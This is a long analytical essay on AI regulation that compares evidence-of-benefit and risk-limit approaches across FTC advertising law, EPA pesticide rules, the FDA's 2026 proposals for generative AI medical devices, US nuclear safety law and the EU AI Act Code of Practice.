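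A lighter rule would make companies prove only what they advertise. US law already requires advertisers to have evidence for their claims, and the Federal Trade Commission enforces this after the product is on sale. In 2025 it acted against Workado, which had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98 per cent accurate, when independent testing found it 53 per cent accurate on general writing. Buyers could not easily have checked the claim themselves, because they would have needed another way to tell which texts were AI-written.

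A developer can avoid this rule by making no specific claims. A drug company can't do that, because the FDA approves a drug only for a stated use. An AI regulator could likewise require developers to name at least the main uses they expect and to publish evidence for each. That would also address AI Now's complaint about vague claims, without requiring developers to prove that the whole model is beneficial.

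A minimum level of reliability, as the Ada Lovelace Institute suggests, would be easier to administer, because developers already run their models through standard tests. But more capable models tend to score higher, and some of the gravest feared harms, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, also grow with capability. A minimum score would therefore keep out weak models that gave people bad advice and let through the models that worry governments most. Requiring proof of efficacy made sense for drugs because sick people were relying on useless ones, but a useless AI model is rarely capable of causing a catastrophe.

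The remaining option is to demand evidence of benefit only when the risk is high. This follows most directly from the argument that proof should be proportionate to harm, and it spares the developers of ordinary products. However, a regulator might be tempted to allow the release of a risky model first and ask for the benefit studies later. Carpenter and Ezell note that five years after the FDA approved a group of new drugs in 2008, companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to carry out further studies.

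### How US pesticide law separates the two

Pesticide regulators have weighed benefits for decades without making most companies submit proof of efficacy. Under the Federal Insecticide, Fungicide, and Rodenticide Act, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) registers a pesticide if, among other things, it will do its job without "unreasonable adverse effects on the environment". The act defines these to include any unreasonable risk to people or the environment, "taking into account the economic, social, and environmental costs and benefits" of using the pesticide. But the act also lets the EPA waive the requirement to submit efficacy data, and then register a product without deciding whether its composition justifies the claims on its label.

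The EPA has used this power widely. Its product performance rules excuse most companies from submitting efficacy data, but not those that claim their products control threats to public health, such as disease-causing microbes on surfaces or rodents that may spread disease. In 2022 the agency added specific data requirements for products aimed at certain invertebrates, including mosquitoes, ticks and termites. Companies excused from submitting data must still test their products to make sure they work, and the EPA can ask for the results case by case.

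The exceptions fit the idea of a credence good well. A hospital cleaner cannot see the bacteria that a weak disinfectant leaves behind, and patients fall ill. A homeowner may not learn for years that a termite treatment failed. A farmer whose weeds survive, by contrast, will notice within weeks and buy something else next year.

The EPA still considers benefits despite the waiver. When a pesticide's risks are worrying, agency staff can estimate what growers would lose without it, given the other chemicals and methods available. These estimates cover particular crops and pests, which makes them more useful than a company's general assurance that its product is valuable. The act also forbids the EPA from refusing a pesticide because it is not essential. For pesticide residues in food, Congress set a separate health standard that mostly leaves benefits out.

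The pesticide precedent applies only partly to general-purpose AI. Every pesticide label lists the crops or sites, the pests and the dose, and it is illegal to use the product in a way that conflicts with the label. The EPA knows roughly how many acres are at stake and what a lost harvest is worth. Nobody has comparable figures for a general-purpose model, and no law confines its users to a label. But an AI regulator can likewise be obliged to consider benefits while choosing, product by product, who has to produce the evidence and how much.

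Under that approach, AI developers would not have to submit efficacy data for uses such as drafting letters or writing ordinary code, where customers can judge the results and outside researchers are already measuring them. A company selling a model to screen applicants or advise patients would have to submit a controlled study, as the maker of a disinfectant does.

A model with a dangerous capability needs different evidence, because most of its benefits do not depend on that capability. Suppose a model's uses are worth $100 billion a year, and $98 billion of that would remain if the developer blocked detailed help with engineering viruses. Only the other $2 billion counts in favour of releasing the model without the block. A developer who cited the full $100 billion would make the mistake Lipsitch warned about in pathogen research, crediting a dangerous project with benefits that a safer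 one could provide. The regulator should ask the developer which virologists need the blocked help, what they would do with it, and whether giving it to them alone would be enough.

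## The FDA's 2026 ideas for testing generative AI medical devices

The FDA has probably come closer than any other regulator to designing an efficacy test for AI products that give medical advice. On 18 August 2026, it released *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper about devices that use generative AI, meaning models that produce new text, images or other content. The FDA says the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and proposes no change of policy. The agency posed 26 questions in the paper and accepted comments until 19 October 2026.

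The FDA also left open whether current law allows the approach it describes. Mondaq's *FDA's Generative AI Discussion Paper Signals A Break From The Past* (2026) argues that Congress would almost certainly have to change the statute. Lenz's *Regulating a Moving Target* (2026) argues that the testing before sale fits existing processes and that only the controls after sale may need new powers. Lenz's reading seems more accurate, since the FDA already asks device companies for laboratory tests and clinical studies.

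### Why ordinary software tests fall short

The FDA normally tests medical software on a representative sample of inputs. A program that measures the heart on a scan takes one kind of image and returns a number, so a few hundred scans can show how often it is wrong. But a patient can type anything into a conversational device, and the same question may produce different answers. The FDA concluded that the range of inputs and outputs "may be too large for such testing to be practical" (Eglovitch 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*).

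The company that wants to sell the device, called the sponsor, often builds it on a foundation model that the sponsor does not own. "Foundation model" is the FDA's term for a general-purpose model that others adapt. The sponsor may not know how the developer trained the model, and the developer can change it after the device is on sale.

The FDA would treat the device somewhat like a doctor. A medical board examines a trainee's knowledge and reasoning rather than testing her on every patient she will ever meet, and senior colleagues then supervise her work. The FDA would likewise give a device a broad exam, which it calls benchmarking, and then check it on real or realistic patients. Sponsors would test the finished product, with its instructions and safeguards, not just the foundation model.

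Exams work for doctors partly because a trainee who can answer hard questions about heart failure has nearly always learned the easy things too, and has spent years on hospital wards. A model's abilities are less reliably connected, which weakens the comparison. Digital Health Insights' *FDA floats “board exam” model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026) notes that an early version of ChatGPT got a passing score on the US medical licensing exam in 2023, but had not replaced clinicians three years later. A useful exam for a device has to cover things that examiners take for granted in a person, such as giving the same answer when asked the same question twice.

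### The two-axis risk grid

How much evidence a sponsor needs would depend on where the device falls on a grid, with one axis for how independently it acts and the other for how bad the consequences could be if somebody relies on a wrong output. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) lists four positions on the first axis: giving information, directing someone to act, acting under a clinician's supervision, and acting alone.

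*FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), the fullest account of the proposals, is by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review. In the FDA examples it reports, suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy is low on the grid, while advising whether to go to hospital with chest pain is high, even though the device only gives information. Among devices that act by themselves, one that prescribed antibiotics for a confirmed throat infection would carry less risk than one that ordered clot-dissolving drugs for a stroke.

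In the FDA's view, adding "talk to your doctor" does not make an output less directive, so companies could not avoid a high position through careful wording. The agency would assess a conversation by where it might realistically lead, since a chat that begins with general facts can end with instructions. It may place devices for patients higher than devices for doctors, because patients are less able to spot a mistake.

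Lenz compares the grid to the standard engineering method of multiplying the probability of harm by its severity, but the independence axis covers only part of that probability. Expected harm per use is *e* × *m* × *s*, where *e* is the chance that the output is wrong, *m* is the chance that nobody catches the mistake in time, and *s* is the severity of the result. Independence raises *m* but does not determine *e*. If the errors are equally severe, a device that acts alone and is wrong once in 1,000 uses is as dangerous as one that is wrong once in 100 under a doctor who catches nine mistakes in ten. A sponsor can therefore use the grid to judge how good its evidence should be, but only testing can show how risky the device is. The grid also leaves out benefit, which comes in only when the sponsor compares the device with something else.

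### The exam and the clinical check

The exam would have up to ten elements, and sponsors would use those that apply to their device. Three concern safety: recognising an emergency, staying within the device's scope, and admitting uncertainty. Four concern clinical skill: medical knowledge, gathering information, calculations such as drug doses, and communication. Two test whether results hold up across different phrasings of a question and different groups of patients. The last applies to agentic devices, which carry out several steps by themselves.

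Several elements penalise too much caution as well as recklessness. A device that refuses reasonable questions fails on scope, and one that sends everybody to an emergency department fails on escalation. Without such rules, companies could pass the safety tests with a useless device.

Sponsors would set the test methods and pass marks in advance. The judges, including any language model used as a judge, would have to be independent of both the sponsor and the developer of the device's model. The FDA is wary of public test sets because the answers may have been in a model's training data. Lenz's more basic objection is that pass marks should follow from what the designers required the device to do, and the FDA does not discuss how to write such requirements for a product with variable outputs.

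Because a device can pass an exam and still do badly with real patients, the FDA would add what it calls clinical confirmation. It lists five methods, in order of increasing rigour:

- running the device on past patients' records
- "shadow deployment", in which it works on live cases but nobody acts on its output
- conversations with actors trained to play patients
- clinicians' review of its work on real cases
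- a prospective study, which may be a randomised trial

The FDA does not expect every device to need a prospective study. That is a large departure from drug law.

### What the device has to beat

A drug trial might use a placebo as the comparison, but for many generative AI devices the FDA suggests using the consensus of a panel of qualified clinicians or a median clinician in practice. When a doctor uses the device, the relevant result might be how well the doctor and device perform together.

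The choice of comparison can decide whether a device appears to have any benefit. Suppose the median doctor agrees with an expert panel on 80 of 100 cases and the device agrees on 84. The device would fail if it had to match the panel but pass if it had to match the median doctor, with a benefit of four better answers per 100 cases. In practice, though, it has no benefit if doctors ignore it and still get only 80 right, and it does harm if they trust its mistakes and drop to 77. For any device that a doctor will use, the most informative comparison is therefore the one that tests the doctor and device together.

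None of these comparisons shows whether patients get better. Agreement with clinicians is a surrogate endpoint, and the FDA acknowledges that such studies "may not be powered around traditional effectiveness endpoints", so they may include too few patients to detect an effect on health. Relying on a surrogate is easier to accept for a task like reading an X-ray, where doctors know how a correct reading leads to better treatment, than for a device that coaches people through depression.

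The median clinician can also be too low or too high a standard. A patient who would otherwise see a specialist would get worse care from a device that is only as good as the median generalist. Someone who would otherwise see nobody for a month might gain a great deal from a device that is slightly worse than a doctor. Device reviewers could allow for this by asking what the intended users would do without the product, as the FDA's drug reviewers do.

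### A triage assistant, step by step

A company might build a triage assistant on another firm's foundation model. Adults registered with a health system would type in new symptoms and get advice to go to an emergency department, see a doctor within a few days, or look after themselves. The company would state this as the intended use and exclude children and pregnant women.

The assistant sits high on the grid because it directs action and the consequences of an error are severe. A man whose heart attack feels like indigestion may die if it tells him to stay at home. Its users are patients, which may place it even higher. The company should expect to need strong evidence, but it could not work out exactly how much. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that the FDA does not say what each region of the grid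 would require or how the grid relates to the three existing device classes.

For the exam, the company would write cases such as the disguised heart attack and describe each in fluent English, in dialect and with spelling mistakes. Some testers would play a patient who insists for ten messages that he is fine, to see whether the assistant gives in. Others would ask about a sick child. The assistant should decline to assess the child but still tell the user to get help in an obvious emergency.

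The company would then compare the assistant with the health system's triage nurses. Suppose 10,000 patients use the service and 300 have a real emergency.

| Patients sent to an emergency department | Median nurse | Assistant | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Of 300 with an emergency | 270 | 285 | 15 more |
| Of 9,700 without one | 1,940 | 2,910 | 970 more |

The assistant causes about 65 unnecessary visits for each extra emergency it catches. Many people would accept that, but a hospital with a full waiting room might not, because the extra visitors delay treatment for patients who never used the app. Comparing the assistant with a median nurse doesn't determine how many unnecessary visits one caught emergency is worth. Somebody still has to decide that, and the company ought to write the number down before it sees the results.

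Confirming these rates on real patients takes a large study. To distinguish a 95 per cent catch rate from 90 per cent with the usual statistical reliability, researchers would need roughly 430 emergencies, which means following more than 14,000 patients. They could do much of this in shadow mode, with the assistant reading each nurse's conversation as it happens. But the assistant cannot ask follow-up questions in that mode, so the company would also need the actors. Only a prospective study would show whether patients follow the assistant's advice, and the FDA should probably require one for a device this high on the grid.

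After launch, the company might rerun the exam periodically, have independent clinicians review samples of real conversations, and watch for drift, a gradual decline in performance as patients or software change. Reviewers would need to target their sampling because missed emergencies are rare. At the rates in the table, the assistant misses 15 emergencies in 10,000 conversations, so a random sample of 500 would contain fewer than one on average. If an update doubled the misses, reviewers would expect to find one or two, which they could not distinguish from chance. It would work much better to check hospital records for patients who arrived seriously ill soon after the assistant told them to stay at home.

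### Master files for other companies' models

The triage company would also have to handle changes to a model it does not control. The FDA asks how sponsors should detect a developer's updates and which changes should need FDA permission. One existing tool is the predetermined change control plan, in which a sponsor describes future modifications and the FDA authorises them along with the device. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) notes that such plans suit generative AI poorly, because sponsors can't easily specify how these systems will change.

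The FDA therefore suggests a "Foundation Model Device Master File". A model's developer could voluntarily send the agency confidential information, such as where the training data came from, the model's known failures on health questions, its results for different groups of patients, and a commitment to announce updates. With the developer's permission, sponsors could cite the file in their own applications without seeing it. The lawyer Brigid Bondoc, quoted in MedTech Dive, compares this to a supplier of gel capsules giving the FDA its recipe without sharing it with the drug companies that buy from it.

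A master file would not authorise the model for any medical use. The sponsor would still have to prove that its own device was safe and effective, perhaps without knowing about a weakness that the FDA could see in the file. If the file showed that the model handled a dialect badly, a reviewer could ask the triage company for more tests on patients who spoke it. The commitment to announce updates would probably help sponsors most, because a company that knows about a change can rerun its exam before patients use the new version.

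Developers' reasons for taking part are less clear. The FDA acknowledges their "limited incentive to disclose" and asks what would make a voluntary file useful. Medical device companies are likely to be a small part of a large developer's business. A developer may also fear that a file of health benchmarks would look like evidence that it intends its own chatbot for medical use. Sponsors could put some pressure on developers to file by choosing models whose developers had done so.

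### Accepting more doubt before sale

The FDA's most consequential question is whether to accept "greater premarket uncertainty regarding a GenAI-enabled device's benefit-risk profile" in return for closer monitoring after launch. Innolitics strongly favours this and says it proposed the same trade to an FDA committee in 2024. It argues that a premarket study measures one frozen version on one group of patients, while monitoring covers later versions and catches failures that nobody predicted. Its clients could also earn money before paying for most of the evidence, which is a reason to read its argument with some care.

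The argument holds for performance. A company can also switch off faulty software within minutes, much faster than pharmacies can return a drug. But without a comparison group, a regulator learns much less about benefit from monitoring. If the FDA authorised the triage assistant before anyone knew whether it did better than the nurses, re-running the exam every month would never show whether it did. One solution is to introduce the device at clinics in a random order, so that the clinics still waiting serve as the comparison group.

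The FDA would also need a way to make companies finish the work, because they have a poor record of completing studies they promised after drug approvals. An authorisation could lapse if a company stopped sending monitoring data, much as the natalizumab programme withheld doses when a checklist was missing.

Lenz doubts the agency will make the trade. Its guidance on device benefits and risks already allows data collected after sale to fill some gaps, but in her experience its reviewers have been reluctant to accept it for this purpose. The FDA is, however, trying something similar on a small scale. MedTech Dive reports that the agency's TEMPO pilot exempts selected digital health products from premarket authorisation while their makers collect data on real use. One participant, Limbic, offers cognitive behavioural therapy by phone through an AI voice agent.

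### The comments and what comes next

The FDA received more than 500 comments with widely differing advice, according to *GenAI*, a news item from the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation whose members include device makers and foundation model providers, supports the grid in principle. It wants clear criteria and worked examples, because two companies could place similar devices differently. It also warns that sharp boundaries between categories would lead companies to design around the boundaries instead of reducing the risk.

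The Chamber also objects to the word "competency", arguing that it implies a general ability that no device has shown. The Chamber would instead test each device on the specific tasks it is meant to perform. The objection is a fair warning about marketing, but the two positions may be close in practice, because the FDA already proposes to choose exam elements by intended use. The Chamber's request that the FDA not presume higher risk just because the user is a patient is less convincing, because a patient who receives wrong advice at home usually has nobody to check it.

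Some people outside the industry want the FDA to go further. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that she welcomed the focus on monitoring because current standards are too loose. She also said vendors' products do not always keep working well after hospitals buy them.

Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* reports that Rick Abramson, who directs the FDA's digital health centre, wants to turn the responses into formal guidance, some broad and some on particular topics. Covington expects that to take months or years. The FDA published a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, and its main guidance came years later.

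### Why the scheme needs a stated intended use

Every step in evaluating the triage assistant depended on its intended use, the company's statement of who would use it and for what. This is the counterpart of a drug's indication. It determined how severe a mistake could be, which cases belonged in the exam and which questions the assistant should refuse. It also made it sensible to compare the assistant with the median triage nurse. Without an intended use, the FDA would have no task on which to set a pass mark.

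US law defines a medical device by its intended purpose, such as diagnosing or treating disease, and the FDA says it "does not regulate GenAI as such". MedTech Dive reports that the agency does not currently regulate commercial chatbots, though people often consult them about their health. In one study cited at an FDA advisory meeting, nearly a quarter of people who used large language models said they had used one for mental health. Someone with chest pain could put the same question to a general chatbot and to the triage assistant and get the same answer from the same underlying model, but only the triage company would have to study thousands of patients first.

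This gives companies a reason to avoid medical claims. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer who advises on FDA matters, told MedTech Dive that most generative AI tools in health care are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space", for instance by sticking to administrative work. A company can also keep the AI's role narrow. According to Innolitics, the clearance of UpDoc, a system that talks to patients between appointments, covers a language model for the conversation and a fixed protocol behind it. That may be why, months after UpDoc's clearance in December 2025, a government spokesperson could say that the FDA had authorised no generative AI device.

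The FDA could try to infer an intended use from how a chatbot behaves. Crowell & Moring advises companies to reconsider whether products that offer health information "even if framed as educational" are outside the agency's reach, but Covington notes that the FDA did not clarify which functions count as devices. Even if the agency claimed authority over a general chatbot, the scheme would fit badly. A person who types "crushing chest pain" may be a patient, a nursing student or a novelist, so nobody could say what share of such messages are emergencies or how many unnecessary hospital visits the answers cause. The agency can limit a drug to a safer use, but it could do the same for a chatbot only by making the developer block health questions, which would take advice away from people who have no doctor to ask.

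Parts of the exam would still work for general chatbots, even without an intended use. An independent laboratory could run the heart attack cases on every popular chatbot after each update and publish how many patients each one sent to hospital and how many it wrongly reassured. The FDA already asks whether independent organisations could run benchmarks for devices. Tests of general chatbots would help people decide which one to trust with a symptom, though no regulator could block the sale of one that performed poorly.

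## Limits on risk that leave benefits out, in nuclear power and EU AI rules

A regulator who cannot measure a product's benefits can still limit its risks. The Delaney Clause does this for food additives that cause cancer, and US nuclear law does it for reactors. A reactor accident could harm thousands of people who live nearby, whether or not they buy the plant's electricity, much as a virus that escapes from a laboratory could harm people outside it. The Atomic Energy Act requires the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, to ensure "adequate protection to the health and safety of the public". A plant that doesn't meet this standard may not run, however badly the region needs its power. The European Union's rules for the most advanced AI models also limit risk without counting benefits, but each developer sets the limit for its own models.

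### Why costs cannot lower the nuclear standard

After a reactor opens, engineers often develop better safety equipment, and the NRC has to decide whether to make the owner install it, a change the agency calls a backfit. Under a rule it adopted in 1985, the NRC would order a backfit only if it would increase safety substantially and by enough to justify the cost. The rule appeared to exempt changes that a plant needed for adequate protection from this test. But the NRC told the court reviewing the rule that it would weigh costs whenever it considered raising the standard of adequate protection itself.

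The D.C. Circuit struck the rule down for that reason in *Union of Concerned Scientists v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1987). The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, had argued that the NRC could never consider costs. Judge Abner Mikva's opinion held that the NRC must decide what adequate protection requires, and impose it on every plant, without regard to cost or to an owner's "pleas of poverty". The opinion did allow the NRC to use ordinary cost-benefit analysis when ordering improvements beyond that level. The court also accepted that the NRC would have to tolerate some risk even with adequate protection.

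Mikva relied partly on a 1961 Supreme Court case about a company that was building a reactor before the government had found it safe to operate. The unions that sued feared that officials would hesitate to refuse an operating licence once the company had spent so much. The Court answered that the regulator could not take the investment into account.

He also cited a 1973 decision by the NRC's predecessor, which had refused to weigh the need for the Maine Yankee plant against its dangers. The agency reasoned that a nuclear plant "is no safer because it is needed". The chance of a meltdown doesn't depend on how many people want the electricity, but how much risk people should accept may well depend on what they get in return, and the Maine Yankee reasoning doesn't settle that. The court had a stronger argument that Congress had settled it, because Congress had expressly told other agencies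 to weigh costs but wrote a nuclear standard that mentions only health and safety.

Judge Stephen Williams agreed with the court's result but thought its ruling was too broad. He imagined an energy shortage so severe that losing nuclear power would kill more people than an expensive safety measure would save. Ignoring cost would then turn the Act into a virtual "suicide pact", though he thought such a shortage unlikely. Williams also explained that the NRC needs some room to consider cost because a new safety device may be cheap to build into a future plant but very expensive to add to an old one. If the NRC could never consider cost, it would have to demand the device everywhere or nowhere.

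The NRC rewrote the rule in 1988. According to an NRC summary, under the new version the agency does not consider costs when it ensures, defines or redefines adequate protection. The D.C. Circuit upheld the new rule in July 1989 in *Union of Concerned Scientists v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Com'n*.

### The numbers in the safety goals

The Atomic Energy Act gives no figure for adequate protection. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, where part of a reactor's core melted, the NRC's standing committee of expert advisers tried to set figures. Its 1980 proposal, described in the NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, gave each kind of risk an upper limit that a plant should not exceed and a lower level to aim for. Owners would also have to make any improvement that cost less than $1 million per later cancer death avoided, or $5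 million per early death avoided.

The committee based its limit on cancer deaths from nuclear power on a comparison with coal, the main alternative. It estimated that pollution from a coal-fired plant kills 10 to 200 people for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours, roughly what a large reactor generates in 15 months. For the same output from a nuclear plant, it proposed an upper limit of 10 deaths and a goal of fewer than two. The committee considered what people would use instead of nuclear power but left out the value of the electricity. It also gave extra weight to large accidents by raising the number of early deaths to the power of 1.2, so an accident that killed 1,000 people would count as about 4,000 deaths.

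Under the NRC's final policy of August 1986, people living near a nuclear plant should bear no significant additional risk, and the risk to society should be comparable to or less than that of competing ways of generating electricity. The agency attached two numerical objectives to these goals, and its staff have also used two other figures as guidance.

| Risk | Figure | How the NRC has used it |
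| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt death from a reactor accident, for people within a mile | 0.1 per cent of the risk from all other accidents | Objective since 1986 |
| Fatal cancer from the plant, for people within ten miles | 0.1 per cent of the risk from all other causes | Objective since 1986 |
| A large release of radioactive material | Under 1 in 1,000,000 per reactor per year | Guideline proposed in 1986, which staff could not turn into a workable definition |
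| Severe damage to the reactor core | Under 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year | Benchmark for judging regulations since 1990 |

At the death rates the NRC usually assumes, the two objectives come to annual risks of about one in 2 million for prompt death and one in 500,000 for cancer. A fleet of 100 reactors that exactly met the core damage benchmark would average one core damage accident a century.

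The NRC chose 0.1 per cent as a matter of judgement. It considered the figure low enough that people near a plant would have no special reason to worry, but also said that a higher risk would not necessarily be significant. Many companies that commented preferred 1 per cent. The figure for large releases caused more trouble, because the NRC had chosen it before deciding what counted as "large". In 1993 staff reported that any definition they tried would make the guideline several orders of magnitude stricter than the two health objectives, and the Commission let them stop working on one.

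None of these numbers is the legal standard. In 1990 the NRC said that it decides case by case whether a plant provides adequate protection, and that it uses the safety goals to judge its regulations as a whole. It also considered estimates of accident risk too uncertain to use as licensing requirements. The NRC presumes that a plant is safe enough if it follows the regulations, though it can demand more if it discovers a new hazard. The limit on risk for American reactors is therefore a large body of engineering rules that is not tied to a stated probability.

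### Paying for safety above the minimum

To require a backfit that goes beyond adequate protection, the NRC has to find that it would substantially increase safety and that the increase justifies the cost. Its staff consider a backfit clearly substantial if it lowers the yearly chance of core damage by at least one in 10,000. Suppose a device would lower the chance by one in 10,000 at a plant with 20 years left to run, and that an accident would do $100 billion of harm. Ignoring discounting, the device would prevent an expected $200 million of harm, so the NRC could require it if it cost $50 million but not if it cost $300 million.

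If the plant needed the same device for adequate protection, the owner would have to pay the $300 million or close the plant. The owner would weigh the value of the electricity in deciding whether the plant is worth the money, but the regulator wouldn't have to estimate that value.

### Congress tells the NRC to consider the benefits of nuclear power

President Biden signed the ADVANCE Act, a law meant to speed up reactor construction, on 9 July 2024. Section 501 gave the NRC a year to change its mission statement so that it committed the agency to efficient regulation that would not "unnecessarily limit" the use of nuclear energy or its benefits to society, according to an NRC paper. In October 2024 the NRC's lawyers offered the commissioners four ways to comply, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025), a group that promotes advanced reactors.

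The Breakthrough Institute's *Considering Nuclear Energy's Benefit to Society* argues for a large change, on the grounds that the whole purpose of the act is to advance those benefits. Christopher Hanson, who chaired the NRC at the time, read the act more narrowly in *Chair Hanson's Views on SECY-24-0083*. He pointed out that Congress had said its instruction neither changed the agency's independence nor expanded its authority.

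The NRC (2025) approved its new mission statement in January of that year. The agency now protects health and safety "by enabling the safe and secure use and deployment" of nuclear technology. World Nuclear News' *US NRC adds 'enabling' focus to mission statement* also prints the old version, which committed the agency to "reasonable assurance of adequate protection". The new version omits the phrase "adequate protection". In November 2025 the agency sent Congress *Mission Alignment* (2025), a report on the statement and the guidance staff had received for carrying it out.

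President Trump went further in a May 2025 executive order, telling the NRC to consider not only safety but also how more nuclear power would benefit the economy and national security when it licenses reactors. He also told the agency to rewrite its regulations by November 2026 and to reconsider the principle that owners should keep radiation doses as low as reasonably achievable.

As of October 2026, the NRC has instructions to consider benefits, but its legal standard of adequate protection leaves them out. Neither the ADVANCE Act nor the order removed that standard, and a president cannot amend a statute by order. The 1987 court based the exclusion of costs on the meaning of the Act. The NRC has had even less room to adopt a different reading on its own since 2024, when the Supreme Court ended deference to agencies' readings of unclear laws. The word "unnecessarily" also limits what Congress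 asked for, since any measure a plant needs for adequate protection is by definition necessary. So benefits can properly affect how fast the NRC works, how much paperwork it demands and which improvements it orders above the minimum.

Benefits could also affect the minimum itself without anyone admitting it. Because adequate protection has no numerical definition, officials under pressure to approve reactors could accept weaker evidence or thinner safety margins and still call the protection adequate. Outsiders would find this hard to detect, and harder to challenge than a published cost-benefit analysis.

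### How the EU Code decides whether a risk is acceptable

The EU's AI Act of 2024 places extra duties on companies that provide general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning risks that are specific to the most capable models and could spread widely, for instance to public health or security. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Providers must assess and mitigate these risks, but the Act does not specify how much risk is too much.

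The *Safety & Security Chapter*, which the European Commission published in July 2025 as part of a voluntary Code of Practice, offers companies one way to comply. Independent experts led the nine-month drafting and expected only 5 to 15 companies to face these duties. Under Commitment 4, a company has to decide in advance what risk it will accept. It must write its criteria and reasons into a safety framework and share that framework with the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

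The criteria must take the form of tiers for four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers. Each tier describes something a model can do, and the company must be able to measure whether a model has reached it. At least one tier must be beyond what the current model can do. The company also describes the safeguards each tier would require and explains why its scheme keeps the risk acceptable.

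It then has to apply these criteria with a safety margin that allows for improvements to the model after testing, tests that fail to bring out everything the model can do, and safeguards that users get around. Suppose a company's upper tier for cyberattacks starts when a model completes half of a set of simulated break-ins, and its new model completes 38 per cent. The company thinks better prompting could add ten percentage points and later upgrades another five. The adjusted score is 53 per cent, so the company should treat the model as having reached the tier and apply the stricter safeguards.

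A company may go ahead with developing, selling or using a model only if it finds the systemic risks acceptable. Otherwise it must take the necessary steps, such as withholding the model, restricting who can use it or recalling it, and must add safeguards and repeat the assessment. If it goes ahead, it sends the AI Office a report with a detailed justification, the conditions under which that justification would fail, and an account of how it made the decision and whether outsiders had any say.

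The AI Office does not have to approve the release, so this is not approval regulation. The company provides the report by the time the model goes on sale, though a company acting in good faith can send an interim version then and the rest up to 15 business days later. The Code also lets the company express the risk estimates behind its decision in words, such as a rating of "moderate" or a grid entry that pairs "unlikely" with "high" impact.

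### Where the EU texts mention benefits

Neither Commitment 4 nor the reasons a company must give for proceeding include benefits. The Code defines "appropriate", a word it uses often, as suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating systemic risk. A company therefore cannot easily argue that a weak safeguard is appropriate because a stronger one would drive away customers.

The sixth of the Code's introductory recitals does mention benefits. In it, signatories recognise that progress in safety includes methods that address risks "while maintaining beneficial capabilities", such as reducing biological risks without unduly weakening a model's use in medicine. This concerns the choice between safeguards. If two filters block the same dangerous requests but one also blocks ordinary cancer research, the other fits the recital better. The recital doesn't allow a company to accept a greater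 danger because its model is useful to cancer researchers.

Some benefits can also count as reductions in risk. The Code lists the balance between attackers and defenders among the factors in systemic risk, so a company could argue that a model that finds software flaws helps defenders fix them before attackers exploit them. This argument is legitimate under a risk ceiling because it concerns the same harm, but the model's value for tutoring or translation doesn't count.

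Article 7 of the AI Act does mention benefits. It lets the Commission add uses to the Act's list of high-risk ones, which already includes screening job applicants, if they are at least as risky as those on the list. One of the 11 factors the Commission must consider is "the magnitude and likelihood of benefit of the deployment of the AI system" for individuals, groups or society. The Act does not specify how much weight to give this factor, which fits awkwardly in a comparison of risks because, as Maine Yankee explained, a use doesn't become safer by being valuable. The factor presumably lets the Commission spare a very useful application from extra paperwork. Article 7 has no bearing on whether a company may release a general-purpose model, because it covers particular uses, and adding a use to the list brings extra duties without banning it.

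Under the EU's 2017 regulation on medical devices, risks must be acceptable "when weighed against the benefits to the patient". EU lawmakers wrote nothing similar into the duties for general-purpose models, so the omission looks deliberate, much as the American judges thought Congress had chosen its words about reactors deliberately.

### Comparison with a model already on sale

A company can reduce its work under the Code by showing that a new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model must have been on the market before the Code was published, or have since been found acceptable in the full risk assessment. The company must also know the reference model well and have no other reason to think that model's risks are unacceptable.

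The company must then meet three conditions for each systemic risk. It must foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause harm. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on simple tests of general and dangerous abilities, apart from small increases that do not materially add to the risk. There must also be no known difference, such as in its safeguards, that would make the new model materially more dangerous. A company that succeeds can skip outside evaluation and some reporting.

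The comparison resembles marginal risk but is stricter about which models can serve as references. The Code assumes that a company knows its own models well enough to use them. To use anyone else's model, the company would need all the information required for a full assessment, including the model's internal parameters. It therefore can't use this comparison to argue that a rival already sells something equally dangerous. It can still make such arguments when it assesses a risk, because companies are supposed to look at other models on the market at that stage. The Code also drops its security requirements for any model less capable than one that people can freely download.

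Older models qualify as references without any assessment under the Code, because they were already on sale. The risk accepted in a reference can also rise over time. If a new model passes the comparison and completes the full assessment, the Code does not prevent the company from using it as the reference for the next one. Ten successive increases of 2 per cent, each too small to matter, would compound to 22 per cent. The same problem arises when a regulator compares each new opioid with a market that includes the last one. Critics have long made this complaint about the FDA's process for clearing medical devices that resemble older ones.

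### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission has had the power to enforce the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself, and require the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers have until August 2027 to make models that were on sale before August 2025 comply. Companies that refused to sign the Code, such as Meta, have the same duties but must show in some other way that they comply.

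The Commission could most easily act against a signatory that breaks its own rules, for example by releasing a model that has reached a risk tier without adding the safeguards it promised. It would be much harder to show that a company's tiers were too lenient. The Code requires a "state-of-the-art" framework, so officials can compare one company's limits with another's, but that won't help if they are all lenient. Officials would also need the expertise to dispute a developer's tests. When the Code came out, the experts who had led its drafting urged the Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100 staff.

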